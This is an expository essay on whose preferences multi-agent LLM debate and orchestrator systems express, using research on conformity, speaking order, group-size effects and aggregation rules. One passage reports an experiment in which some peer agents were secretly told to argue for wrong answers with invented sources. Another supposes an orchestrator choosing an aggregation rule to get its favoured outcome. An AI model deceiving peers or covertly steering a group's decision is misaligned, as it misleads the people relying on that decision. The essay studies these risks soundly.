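Their model treats each agent as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose each of five identical agents has six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. After each round, every agent adds one ball to its urn for each of the five answers, including its own. On average, three of the five answers are right, which leaves nine right balls out of 15, or 60% again. A round with five right answers raises the share to 73%, and a round with none lowers it to 40%. The expected share after each round equals the share before it, which makes the sequence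 of shares a *martingale*.

The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees. This holds for identical agents that all see one another. The theorem also assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments behind them, so an agent that recognised a good argument could do better than the model predicts.

The majority's accuracy can change even when the expected belief stays constant. In the urn example, a majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 67.5% after one round. The shared balls make the agents' answers more alike, so voting cancels slightly fewer errors.

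The proof doesn't depend on the answer being right, so it also applies to preferences between plans. Suppose five agents share one ranking, follow it 60% of the time on each pair, and debate the three pairs separately. After the debate, each agent still follows the ranking 60% of the time on average, and its answers on different pairs are still independent, so its cycle rate stays at 24%. The majority's cycle rate rises from 21.7% to 21.9%, so in this model debate makes the group very slightly less consistent and doesn't change the consistency of individual agents.

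With Condorcet's rankings, the theorem's condition fails because the agents begin with different beliefs. If they update their urns in the same way, they all drift towards a common belief on each pair that gives the majority's side a probability of two-thirds on average. After many rounds, each agent's own answers would form a cycle about a third of the time, although no agent's did before the debate.

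Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting in groups of five copies of a small model. Each debate ended with a majority vote, and the table shows average accuracy over seven tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting has the highest average for both models. With Qwen, its lead over two rounds of debate comes entirely from one arithmetic test, and both methods average about 73% on the other six tests. With Llama, voting still leads by about 2.5 percentage points when the arithmetic test is excluded.

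Choi and colleagues also tried making agents adopt the previous round's majority answer with 30% probability. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen's two-round debates by about three percentage points. The same rule could make preferences less consistent, since a group with Condorcet's rankings would be more likely to adopt its majority's choices, which form a cycle.

Hao and colleagues' experiment also suggests that copies of one model gain little from seeing one another's responses. The majority answer of their five GPT-4o agents was correct on 76.2% of all 4,900 questions at first, 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone, and 77.35% after they read one another's answers and reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full exchange corrected 107 of the group's answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

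*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules for ending a debate among three Llama 3 8B agents, each with a different expert persona. The agents scored an average of 13.2 percentage points higher on reasoning tests under voting rules than under consensus rules, but 2.8 points higher on knowledge tests under consensus. Voting's advantage on reasoning ranged from 26.4 points for murder mysteries to 13.1 for reading comprehension and 0.2 for questions that take several steps to answer.

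Agents discussed the question under both kinds of rule, so these results don't show that voting without debate is better. Kaesberg and colleagues tested this more directly in a separate experiment, where they varied the number of discussion rounds before a vote from one to ten. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds, although it jumped at the tenth.

Discussion looks more useful when the models differ. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in groups of three and had them exchange short messages until they agreed. The groups estimated the number of disks in a jar, rated papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast football results. In all four tasks, their consensus answers were more accurate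 than averages of independent answers.

For the jars, the consensus had a log-scale error about 16% lower than the error of the average of the same three models' opening estimates. Models improved less when they were shown only one another's numbers than when they had a discussion. Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion, consistent with the findings of Choi and colleagues and Hao and colleagues. But disagreement doesn't guarantee a gain. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), deliberation did worse than a cheaper baseline even on the questions that divided the models most.

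All these comparisons concern accuracy, but the method that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had groups use to rate conference papers would also prevent cycles. Each group agreed on a score from 1 to 10 for one paper at a time. If the hospital's agents debated a score for each plan in the same way, ranking the plans by their stored scores would not produce a cycle, even if the debate had made the scores less accurate.

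## Which agent's preferences win when models debate?

If two agents begin a debate with different answers and end with the same one, at least one has changed its answer. Counting how often each agent does this is a simple way to find out whose preferences the group ends up with.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, did this for 1,000 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the 1,000 posts, out of 3,272, on which human commenters disagreed most. For each post, a model had to choose one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. These questions, like the hospital's choice of plan, have no answer key.

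GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs. In the first set of debates, both models gave a verdict and their reasons simultaneously. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to prioritize reaching the correct verdict and not to switch just to agree. The table shows the share of the 1,000 dilemmas on which each model changed its first verdict.

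| Debate | Change rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude | GPT-4.1 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict. It initially disagreed with Gemini on 464 dilemmas, and the two later agreed on 290 of them. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on only six, so at least 284 of the 290 agreements were on its original verdict. By the same calculation, so were at least 214 of its 245 late agreements with Claude. The pairs' final verdicts therefore resembled GPT-4.1's own. GPT-4.1 blamed the other person in 79% to 85% of its first-round verdicts, while Claude and Gemini did so in only 51% to 56%.

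A model can enter a debate with different preferences from those it has alone. When Gemini judged the posts by itself, it blamed the other person about 27% of the time and both people about 25% of the time. In the first round of a debate, before it had read anything from its partner, those figures were about 51% and 7%. Its first-round verdict matched a verdict it gave alone on only 53% to 54% of posts, compared with about 86% for GPT-4.1. The debate instructions seem to have caused this change in Gemini's preferences.

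Models that conceded also changed their reasons. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured overlap as the number of values two explanations shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap between GPT-4.1 and Gemini rose from 0.27 to 0.42 when they moved from disagreement to agreement, but only from 0.23 to 0.27 when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal autonomy and boundaries.

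An agent's agreement during a debate doesn't show that it would keep its new view. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) points out that researchers can't observe an agent's position directly, so they have to measure whether a stated agreement reflects a real change. An agent that concedes on whether to build or buy might return to its original ranking in the next debate.

### Answering in turn

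In the second set of debates, the models answered one after the other, so the second saw the first's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1 now readily deferred to the other model. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 did.

Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66% of dilemmas when they answered independently. The rise to 90% therefore comes from GPT-4.1 following Claude. The fall to 40% suggests that Claude didn't follow GPT-4.1 and, if anything, moved away from it. Gemini followed whichever model spoke before it, and about 90% of the debates in which it went second ended in the first round.

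When all three models debated together, they ended up agreeing on nearly every dilemma, but the verdict still depended on the speaking order. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude third, over 70% of the debates ended in GPT-4.1's usual verdict, which blames the other person. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT-4.1 also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

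### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a regression to the debates to separate a model's tendency to repeat itself (*inertia*) from its tendency to adopt verdicts that others have given (*conformity*). In each round, the regression gives every possible verdict v a score for model m on dilemma d:

score(v) = θ(m,v) + φ(d,v) + α(m) × repeat(v) + γprev(m) × nprev(v) + γwithin(m) × nwithin(v)

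- θ is the model's baseline preference, or how much it favours v across all dilemmas.
- φ is the dilemma's effect, or how strongly this post draws every model towards v.
- α is inertia. The term repeat(v) is 1 if the model gave verdict v in the previous round and 0 otherwise.
- γprev is conformity to earlier rounds, and nprev(v) counts how often v came up in them.
- γwithin is conformity within a round, and nwithin(v) counts the agents that have already given v in the current round. In simultaneous debates this count is always zero.

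The probability of each verdict is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the five verdicts' scores. So adding 2.12 to a verdict's score multiplies its odds by about 8.3. The table includes DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model that Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested later.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia (α) | 2.12 | 1.48 | 1.02 | 2.29 |
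| Conformity to earlier rounds (γprev) | 0.26 | 0.39 | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| Conformity within a round (γwithin) | 2.22 | 0.03 | 1.65 | −0.70 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 and Claude debate whether the hospital should build or buy, and behave as they did on the moral dilemmas. GPT-4.1 favours building and Claude favours buying. For each model, the baseline and the effect of the question add up to a 1-point lead for its favourite, so it would choose that plan 73% of the time when deciding alone.

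In a simultaneous debate, each model opens with the option it prefers. In the second round, GPT-4.1's lead for build is its own preference (1) plus inertia (2.12) minus conformity to Claude's one earlier answer (0.26), which comes to 2.86. It therefore keeps build with probability 1/(1 + e^−2.86), or 95%. Claude's lead for buy is 1 + 1.48 − 0.39 = 2.09, so it keeps buy 89% of the time and is about twice as likely as GPT-4.1 to switch.

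If the models answer in turn and Claude opens with buy, GPT-4.1 has no earlier answer to repeat. Its lead for build is 1 − 2.22 = −1.22, so it says buy 77% of the time and the debate is over. If GPT-4.1 opens with build, Claude's lead for buy falls only from 1 to 0.97, and it still says buy 73% of the time. Following the same steps through four rounds gives these results, rounded to whole percentages:

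| How the models answer | Both choose build | Both choose buy | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneously | 36% | 15% | 50% |
| In turn, GPT-4.1 first | 54% | 11% | 35% |
| In turn, Claude first | 6% | 91% | 3% |

The models and their preferences are the same in all three rows, but GPT-4.1's plan is more likely to win in two of them, and Claude's is more likely to win in the other.

The example understates GPT-4.1's advantage in the real simultaneous debates, where at least 214 of its 245 late agreements with Claude matched GPT-4.1's position, possibly because the regression uses a single inertia value for both kinds of debate. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen let inertia and conformity interact, the regression fitted better and the estimates changed in size, but the differences between the models mostly remained. They ran each debate only once, so the averages are more reliable than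 the result for any single dilemma.

Instructions affected how often the models changed their verdicts, but GPT-4.1 remained the least likely to change. When the prompt made agreement as important as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often, with the sharpest increase in GPT-4.1. When the prompt told them to convince their opponent, they changed less often, and the share of debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude that ended without agreement rose from 9.4% to 18.4%.

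The open models show that a model can have inertia without conformity. DeepSeek had slightly more inertia than GPT-4.1, but its odds of giving a verdict roughly halved when an earlier speaker in the same round had given that verdict. A developer couldn't have predicted this difference from simultaneous debates, in which both models rarely changed their verdicts.

A model that frequently changes its verdict may still fail to reach agreement. Llama 3.1 8B, which took part only in simultaneous debates, changed its verdict in 45% of cases, more than any other model. Even so, 28% to 31% of its debates ended without agreement, compared with 8% to 15% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

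### The last answer in the list

Order can matter even in a simultaneous debate, because each agent usually receives the other agents' answers as a list. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the position of right and wrong answers in this list affects the outcome.

In one experiment, ten copies of a model answered a question, read one another's solutions and answered again. With Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy on a test of logical deduction was 41.2% when the solutions were in their usual order and 64.0% when the correct ones came last. The gain was smaller for GPT-4o mini, from 87.2% to 90.4%, and Qwen-Plus stayed at 94.0%. A real system can't use this ordering, because sorting the solutions this way requires having the right answer in advance.

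As a practical alternative, Zhang and colleagues put the most popular answer last, which raised the three scores to 50.0%, 89.2% and 94.4%. In a group with Condorcet's three rankings, though, this order would favour the majority's choice in each pair, and those choices form a cycle.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared how the order and number of solutions a model reads affect its answers. They sampled 400 solutions to each of three logic puzzles from Qwen2.5 7B, selected 40 right and 40 wrong ones, and varied how many the model read and in what order. The table shows how often the model's next answer was right.

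| Solutions, in order | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 right | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 40 right, then 10 wrong | 50% | 52% | 20% |
| 40 right, then 40 wrong | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| 40 wrong, then 40 right | 94% | 100% | 78% |

The last two rows use the same 80 solutions in a different order. Ten wrong solutions at the end canceled or outweighed forty right ones before them. This is strong evidence that position has an effect, but it comes from only three puzzles and two small models, with lists far longer than the hospital's three agents would produce. The smaller gains for GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus suggest that more capable models may be less sensitive to position.

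In these results, the last answer listed had the advantage, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini tended to follow the first speaker. The two findings are compatible because a first speaker can influence agents that haven't answered yet. Agents reading a list have all answered already, and the last answer on it seems to influence them most. If a program always lists the agents in the same order, the same agent has the advantage in every debate. Shuffling the list spreads the advantage among the agents but, like choosing the first speaker at random, can make the group's choices less consistent.

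### Capability and allies

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied what happens when a capable model and the majority disagree. They used puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. Teams usually consisted of three different models. The agents discussed one character at a time, and each then decided whether to revise its answer. A majority vote settled each character's role.

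Agents that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority usually ended up wrong, though how often depended heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up right in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but in one team the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%.

These figures measure how often an agent abandoned the mistake, not how often doing so changed the group's answer. But when two agents in a team of three are wrong, the majority becomes right if either one switches to the third agent's correct answer. Wu and colleagues found that such corrections were rare but contributed more to a team's final accuracy than any other change.

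A strong model alone in the minority had less effect. Teams agreed less when one agent started in the minority, especially a strong one, but their final accuracy didn't change significantly. Capability may help an agent resist others more than persuade them. When GPT-5 mini gave an argument that a judge model rated highly, its teammates ended up right 80% of the time on the larger puzzles, compared with 93% when such an argument came from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker teammates can't always recognise a good argument. The teams also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate persuasiveness.

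On questions without a right answer, "stronger" may mean more assertive. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that when agents differ only in the model they run on, the stronger model wins the consensus. It attributes this to each model's "assertion strength", but didn't test whether the same model wins when there is a correct answer. Apparent status can also matter. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents with high-status personas were more persuasive. In the hospital's case, an agent introduced as the chief engineer might have more influence than an identical agent introduced as an assistant.

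### When no member's preferences win

In all these debates, the group's answer came from at least one of its members. Discussion can also move agents to a position that none of them would take alone. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) reports such a shift in groups made up of copies of a single model.

Keshmirian and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and five open models on dilemmas in which harming someone benefits more people, such as pushing one person to their death to save five. Models rated the harmful act from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (acceptable), either alone or in groups of two or three. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree, and each agent then reflected privately and gave a final rating. The researchers repeated each trial three times.

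All six models accepted direct, personal harm more readily in groups. On average, being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by 1.8. If half of a model's ratings were above 4 alone, about 64% would be above 4 in a group. The multiplier was 2.0 for pairs and 1.8 for groups of three, a difference that could be due to chance. For individual models, it ranged from 1.8 for GPT-4.1, whose shift was significant only in groups of three, to 5.2 for Gemma 3. Ratings didn't change significantly for indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several.

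Human groups shift in the same direction, and one study attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. The cause is less clear for language models. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models became more willing to accept harm as a means to an end, but the results on whether they became more impartial are hard to reconcile. The models that answered alone also didn't have six rounds to reconsider, so some of the shift may come from further reasoning rather than from the other agents. Many of Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents similarly changed their answers without seeing anyone else's.

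A shift like this needn't create preference cycles. If discussion adds the same amount to the score of every harmful but beneficial act, the group's choices still fit a single ranking, though not one that any member has alone.

### Larger groups can reverse a preference

Flint, Aiello and colleagues found that interaction between agents can strengthen a preference, create one where none existed, or reverse it (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, 2026). Their agents played a *naming game*. In each step, two randomly chosen agents picked one of two words without seeing each other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the words matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters, and none was instructed to seek agreement across the whole group.

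Each group consisted of copies of one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B. Running thousands of copies would have been expensive, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible sequence of encounters. With two words and five encounters, there are 1,365 such sequences. They used these probabilities to simulate the groups and checked that the simulations matched games played by the actual models.

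The experiments covered 11 pairs of socially sensitive words, with 1,000 simulations per pair in groups of 24. GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups tended to settle on "African". Llama initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but its groups usually settled on "gay". Models with nearly identical initial preferences could also settle on different words. Groups of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

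A reversal is possible because an agent's first choice doesn't show how readily it will abandon that choice. In a simpler version of the game, suppose each agent starts with build 60% of the time and buy 40% of the time. Whenever two agents disagree, the one that chose build switches with probability 50%, and the one that chose buy switches with probability 20%. A disagreement then costs build a supporter with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and gains it one with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. With N agents, the probability that everyone ends up with build is

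(2.8^N − 1) / (4^N − 1)

The chance of choosing build is 60% for one agent, which reflects its initial preference. It falls to 46% for two agents, 33% for three, 17% for five and 3% for ten. In a small group, build can win because most agents happen to start with it. A larger group has more disagreements to resolve, and buy wins most of them.

Flint and colleagues also found that larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o's groups settled on "African" in 59.9% of simulations with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with three copies would have missed it. For two of Llama's word pairs,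 however, large groups often failed to agree on either word.

Agents in this game earn points for matching rather than for choosing well, and in the main design they exchange no arguments, so the game is a poor model of a debate about appointment software. In a variant where agents added short justifications, groups still developed new preferences that were stronger in larger groups, but Flint and colleagues say that reversals need further testing in this variant.

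The results still matter for consistency because, if a large group always settles on the same option in each pair, any three options will either always form a cycle or never form one. Nothing in the game requires the winners of the three pairs to fit one ranking. Flint and colleagues tested separate word pairs rather than sets of three, so their experiments don't show how often cycles would occur.

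### The same models, a different winner

An agent's resistance to revising its answer predicts its influence well when agents answer simultaneously, but can be misleading when they answer in turn. An agent that resists revising its own answer may still adopt another agent's if it sees that answer first. GPT-4.1, for example, resisted revision more than Claude or Gemini did, but also conformed more to other agents' answers within a round.

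Allies strengthen this effect. In the regression, if two agents choose buy before GPT-4.1 first speaks, its 1-point lead for build becomes 1 − 2 × 2.22 = −3.44, and it chooses buy 97% of the time. This assumes that the second ally counts as much as the first. Hao and colleagues' agents also tended to side with the larger group, but in Zhang and colleagues' work, ten late solutions could outweigh forty earlier ones, so more allies aren't always enough. No experiment described here varied resistance, position, capability and allies together, so their relative importance is unknown.

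The hospital can check how much the protocol matters by repeating each comparison with the agents in a different order. It should also question each agent separately afterwards, because *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* notes that an agent may say it agrees without having changed its position. If Claude always speaks first, the system will mostly return Claude's choices. If GPT-4.1 always speaks first, the system will return GPT-4.1's choices more often than Claude's. Both versions of the system could have preferences without cycles and still give opposite answers for every pair of plans.

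## Whose preferences does a system with an orchestrator express?

If the orchestrator makes every choice itself, the system should express the orchestrator's preferences, including any cycles in them. Single deciders dominated the early systems that Zhao and colleagues surveyed, so if this is true, many systems would be exactly as consistent as their orchestrator.

A system expresses its orchestrator's preferences if the orchestrator ignores its workers. But an orchestrator that uses its workers' reports bases each choice on information that can differ from one pair of plans to the next. It may also delegate comparisons, sometimes to different workers. Both using reports and delegating comparisons can make the system's preferences cyclic, even if every agent in it has a consistent ranking.

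### The same decider with different evidence

Suppose the hospital's orchestrator scores each plan out of ten from the workers' reports and picks the plan with the higher score. It always gives build 5 and patch 6. It gives buy 7, or only 4 if the worker who checks the vendor mentions last year's outage. The system ranks the plans patch, build, buy if the worker always mentions the outage, and buy, patch, build if the worker never does. But if the worker mentions it only when buy is compared with build, the system produces the cycle the hospital received at the start: it chooses build over buy by 5 to 4, buy over patch by 7 to 6, and patch over build by 6 to 5.

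The orchestrator used the same standard throughout, so a test of the orchestrator alone, with fixed reports, would show no inconsistency. The hospital could prevent this kind of cycle by having the workers write one report on each plan and reusing those reports in every comparison.

Workers' recommendations can have the same effect as missing facts. Suppose the orchestrator ranks build first, buy second and patch third, and its three workers have Condorcet's rankings. Two of the three workers agree with it on build over buy, and two agree on buy over patch, but two recommend patch over build. If the orchestrator keeps its own view on the first two pairs, the system produces a cycle whenever it defers to the majority on patch over build. An orchestrator that defers 40% of the time would have a cycle rate of 40%, although neither it nor any worker has cyclic preferences.

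*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* measured how easily peers can sway a deciding agent. In each trial, a representative agent read a question, the possible answers, and five peers' answers and reasons, then gave the final answer. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for one particular wrong answer, with made-up sources if necessary. The table shows how often the representative was right when all six agents ran on the same model. The bias questions describe a situation but leave out the fact needed to answer, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The science questions come from MMLU-Pro.

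| Misleading peers, out of five | GPT-4o, bias | Qwen2.5 14B, bias | GPT-4o, science | Qwen2.5 14B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4% | 99.4% | 53.8% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 97.8% | 99.4% | 51.0% | 42.8% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 99.0% | 47.8% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 93.7% | 41.2% | 26.5% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 56.5% | 29.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 7.4% | 19.5% | 8.3% |

The representatives mostly answered correctly with one or two misleading peers, did so less often with three, and usually gave the peers' wrong answer with five. So they neither ignored their peers, which would have produced about the same score in every row, nor merely counted votes, which would have produced a score of zero once three of the five peers gave the same wrong answer. Longer reasoning didn't prevent this. When OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was the representative and GPT-4o supplied the peers, accuracy on similar questions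 about race fell from 98.6% with two misleading peers to 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five.

The other factors had smaller or less regular effects:

- **Capability.** With three misleading peers, a Qwen2.5 7B representative scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro when the peers were also Qwen2.5 7B and 22.6% when they were the larger Qwen2.5 14B. GPT-4o peers lowered it only to 25.2%, so a model may find its own family's arguments especially convincing.
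- **Length.** A single misleading peer became more persuasive when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. On the bias questions, this cost the 7B representative 3 to 4 percentage points. It cost the 14B representative about 10 points when the text contained the answer, but almost nothing when it didn't.
- **Style.** Appeals to expertise, logic or emotion lowered the 14B representative's accuracy by up to 7 points on bias questions without enough information, and had no effect on those with enough. They didn't make the peers more persuasive to the 7B representative.

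Honest workers would probably sway an orchestrator less than peers who will invent sources to win. But a worker can still gain influence by having allies, running on a better model or writing more, and these advantages may change from one pair of options to the next. For example, if the vendor supplies a long brochure, the worker who reads it may write more about buying than anyone writes about patching.

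### Sending each comparison to a specialist

An orchestrator can also produce a cycle without judging anything. Suppose its workers specialise in cost, safety and speed, and each has a consistent ranking:

| Specialist | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | patch | build | buy |
| Safety | build | buy | patch |
| Speed | buy | patch | build |

The orchestrator sends patch and build to the cost specialist, which picks patch. It sends build and buy to the safety specialist, which picks build, and it sends patch and buy to the speed specialist, which picks buy. The system therefore chooses patch over build, build over buy, and buy over patch.

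A cycle can arise even when the routing is careful, since the orchestrator may have sent each pair to the specialist that knew most about the main difference between the options. This is the same problem as in the three-car example, except that each standard now has its own agent. If each specialist gets one of the three pairs, three of the six possible assignments produce a cycle. The cycle remains with only two specialists if the cost specialist also handles the choice between build and buy, because it picks build.

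If one specialist handles all three pairs, no cycle can occur, but the system then has only that specialist's preferences. Storing and adding every specialist's scores would also rule out cycles, though whoever weights the scores decides how much influence each specialist has.

### Do assigned roles make a model less consistent?

The example assumes that each specialist is consistent. In practice, the three specialists may be one model with three different role prompts, and researchers disagree about how such prompts affect a model's consistency. The dispute concerns a test that economists use for people.

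Suppose a model divides 100 points between two accounts, and a coin flip decides which account pays out. In the first round, a point is worth $1 in account A and 50 cents in account B. The model puts 20 points in A and 80 in B, for possible payouts of $20 and $40. In the second round the rates swap, and the model puts 80 points in A and 20 in B, for possible payouts of $40 and $20. In each round, the model could have obtained the other round's payouts with only 80 points, leaving 20 to increase them. No utility function that increases with money can explain both choices.

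An option x is *revealed preferred* to y if the chooser picked x when it could have afforded y, or if a chain of such choices leads from x to y. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the chooser never picks y when x would have cost less than the budget. Because it covers chains, GARP plays the same role for choices from budgets as the ban on cycles does for choices between pairs. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with every good explains them all.

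The usual score is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI. To calculate it, one shrinks every budget to the same fraction of its size when deciding which rejected options the chooser could have afforded. The index is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. It is 0.8 in the example, because each rejected option cost 80 of the 100 points, and 1 if there was no contradiction to begin with. Andrews notes that it can also equal 1 when GARP fails, if a rejected option costs exactly the whole budget.

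A model could get a perfect score of 1 without comparing the rates. If it put 50 points in each account every round, its choices would look perfectly rational because they would maximise the product of the two payouts, whatever the rates were.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 budget choices about risk, time, other people's income and food. Its average score exceeded 0.997 in all four areas, higher than the human participants' scores. Changing the wording of the choices affected the model's scores, but assigning it an age or gender made little difference.

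In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) extended the comparison to specialised agents, such as a biotechnology expert and an economist. According to Andrews's summary, these roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found no such effect. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with 14 assigned personas, including several occupations. Each model made 25 budget choices per run, about either risk or sharing with another person, and repeated the run 100 times for each persona. Adding a persona did not significantly change a model's CCEI in any of the 112 comparisons.

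The test was sensitive enough to detect an effect. Qwen's average score on risky choices fell from 0.980 to 0.739 when Wang and colleagues put all 25 choices into a single prompt, and to 0.902 when they replaced free answers with a list of options. Llama's scores also fell, while GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's hardly changed. At least for small models, how an orchestrator presents a set of questions may matter more than the job title it gives the worker.

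Wang and colleagues provide the stronger evidence on whether a role alone makes a model inconsistent, because they tested four models and many roles. Wen could still be right about particular expert prompts. GPT-3.5 was sensitive to wording, so my guess is that a prompt that changes how a model reads the choices might make it less consistent, even if a plain job title doesn't. None of these models is current.

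In the same work, Wang and colleagues found that personas changed what the models preferred but not how consistent they were. The change in preferences matters more for a system that routes questions. In a second experiment, with games about sharing, cooperation and risk, 35.7% of the comparisons showed a significant change in the model's choices. The figure was 48.3% for occupations and 26.3% for other traits, such as age and gender. So one model given three job titles can behave like three consistent specialists with different rankings, which is enough for the routing example to apply.

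Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, because it isn't clear that the same model should give consistent answers in different roles. That makes sense for testing a model, but the cost, safety and speed specialists would all pass, and the hospital's preferences would still form a cycle.

### Who chooses the rule?

Even when every worker scores every plan, the orchestrator has to combine the scores, often without instructions for doing so. Du (2026) tested what models do without such instructions in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*. The preferences came from two users rather than from worker agents, but the problem is the same.

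In one of Du's cases, two users rate five options from 0 to 10. They give option C a 1 and a 9, and option D two 4s. Adding the ratings selects C, which has the highest total. A rule that protects the less satisfied user selects D, because its lowest rating is higher than that of any other option. Both rules are standard in software that makes recommendations for groups.

Du collected 1,200 cases in which the two rules disagreed, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings from the website MovieLens. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each saw every case in three versions. The first only asked for a joint recommendation, the second told the model to choose a reasonable way of combining the preferences and explain it, and the third told it to leave that choice to the users. The table shows how often the models' recommendations matched the highest total in the first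 two versions. Nearly all the other recommendations in those versions matched the highest minimum.

| Ratings and instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, no rule mentioned | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random ratings, model chooses the rule | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, no rule mentioned | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, model chooses the rule | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

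When Du told the models which rule to use, on a sample of 250 cases, all three picked the right option every time, so these differences don't come from bad arithmetic. The differences also don't show that each model has a settled policy, because GPT favoured the highest total far more often with random ratings than with film ratings, and asking a model to choose the rule moved the results in different directions.

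By choosing the rule, the model influences the outcome even if it has no opinion about the options. In the case above, the second user gets a favourite if the model adds the ratings and a compromise if it doesn't, although the users' ratings are the same either way. An orchestrator with a favourite plan could work out which plan each rule selects and then adopt a rule that selects its favourite. Du's data don't show models doing this, since they record only which option a model picked, not how it chose.

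A system has transitive preferences if its orchestrator always ranks options by total rating or always by lowest rating, because either rule gives each option a fixed score. If the orchestrator switches between the rules, the preferences can form a cycle. Suppose two hospital managers rate build 9 and 1, buy 4 and 4, and patch 5 and 2. The totals are 10, 8 and 7, and the minimums are 1, 4 and 2. Both rules put buy above patch. If the orchestrator uses totals to compare build with buy, and minimums to compare patch with build, the system prefers build to buy, buy to patch, and patch to build. If the orchestrator picks either rule with equal probability for each comparison, this cycle occurs 25% of the time.

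Models seem to change their recommendations even when the prompt stays the same. When Du repeated a prompt, GPT changed its recommendation in 8.0% of cases, Claude in 20.4% and Qwen in 10.0%. Presenting the options as restaurants or travel plans raised GPT's rate to about 15%. Because the models chose from five options at once, we can't infer from these rates how often their pairwise choices would form cycles.

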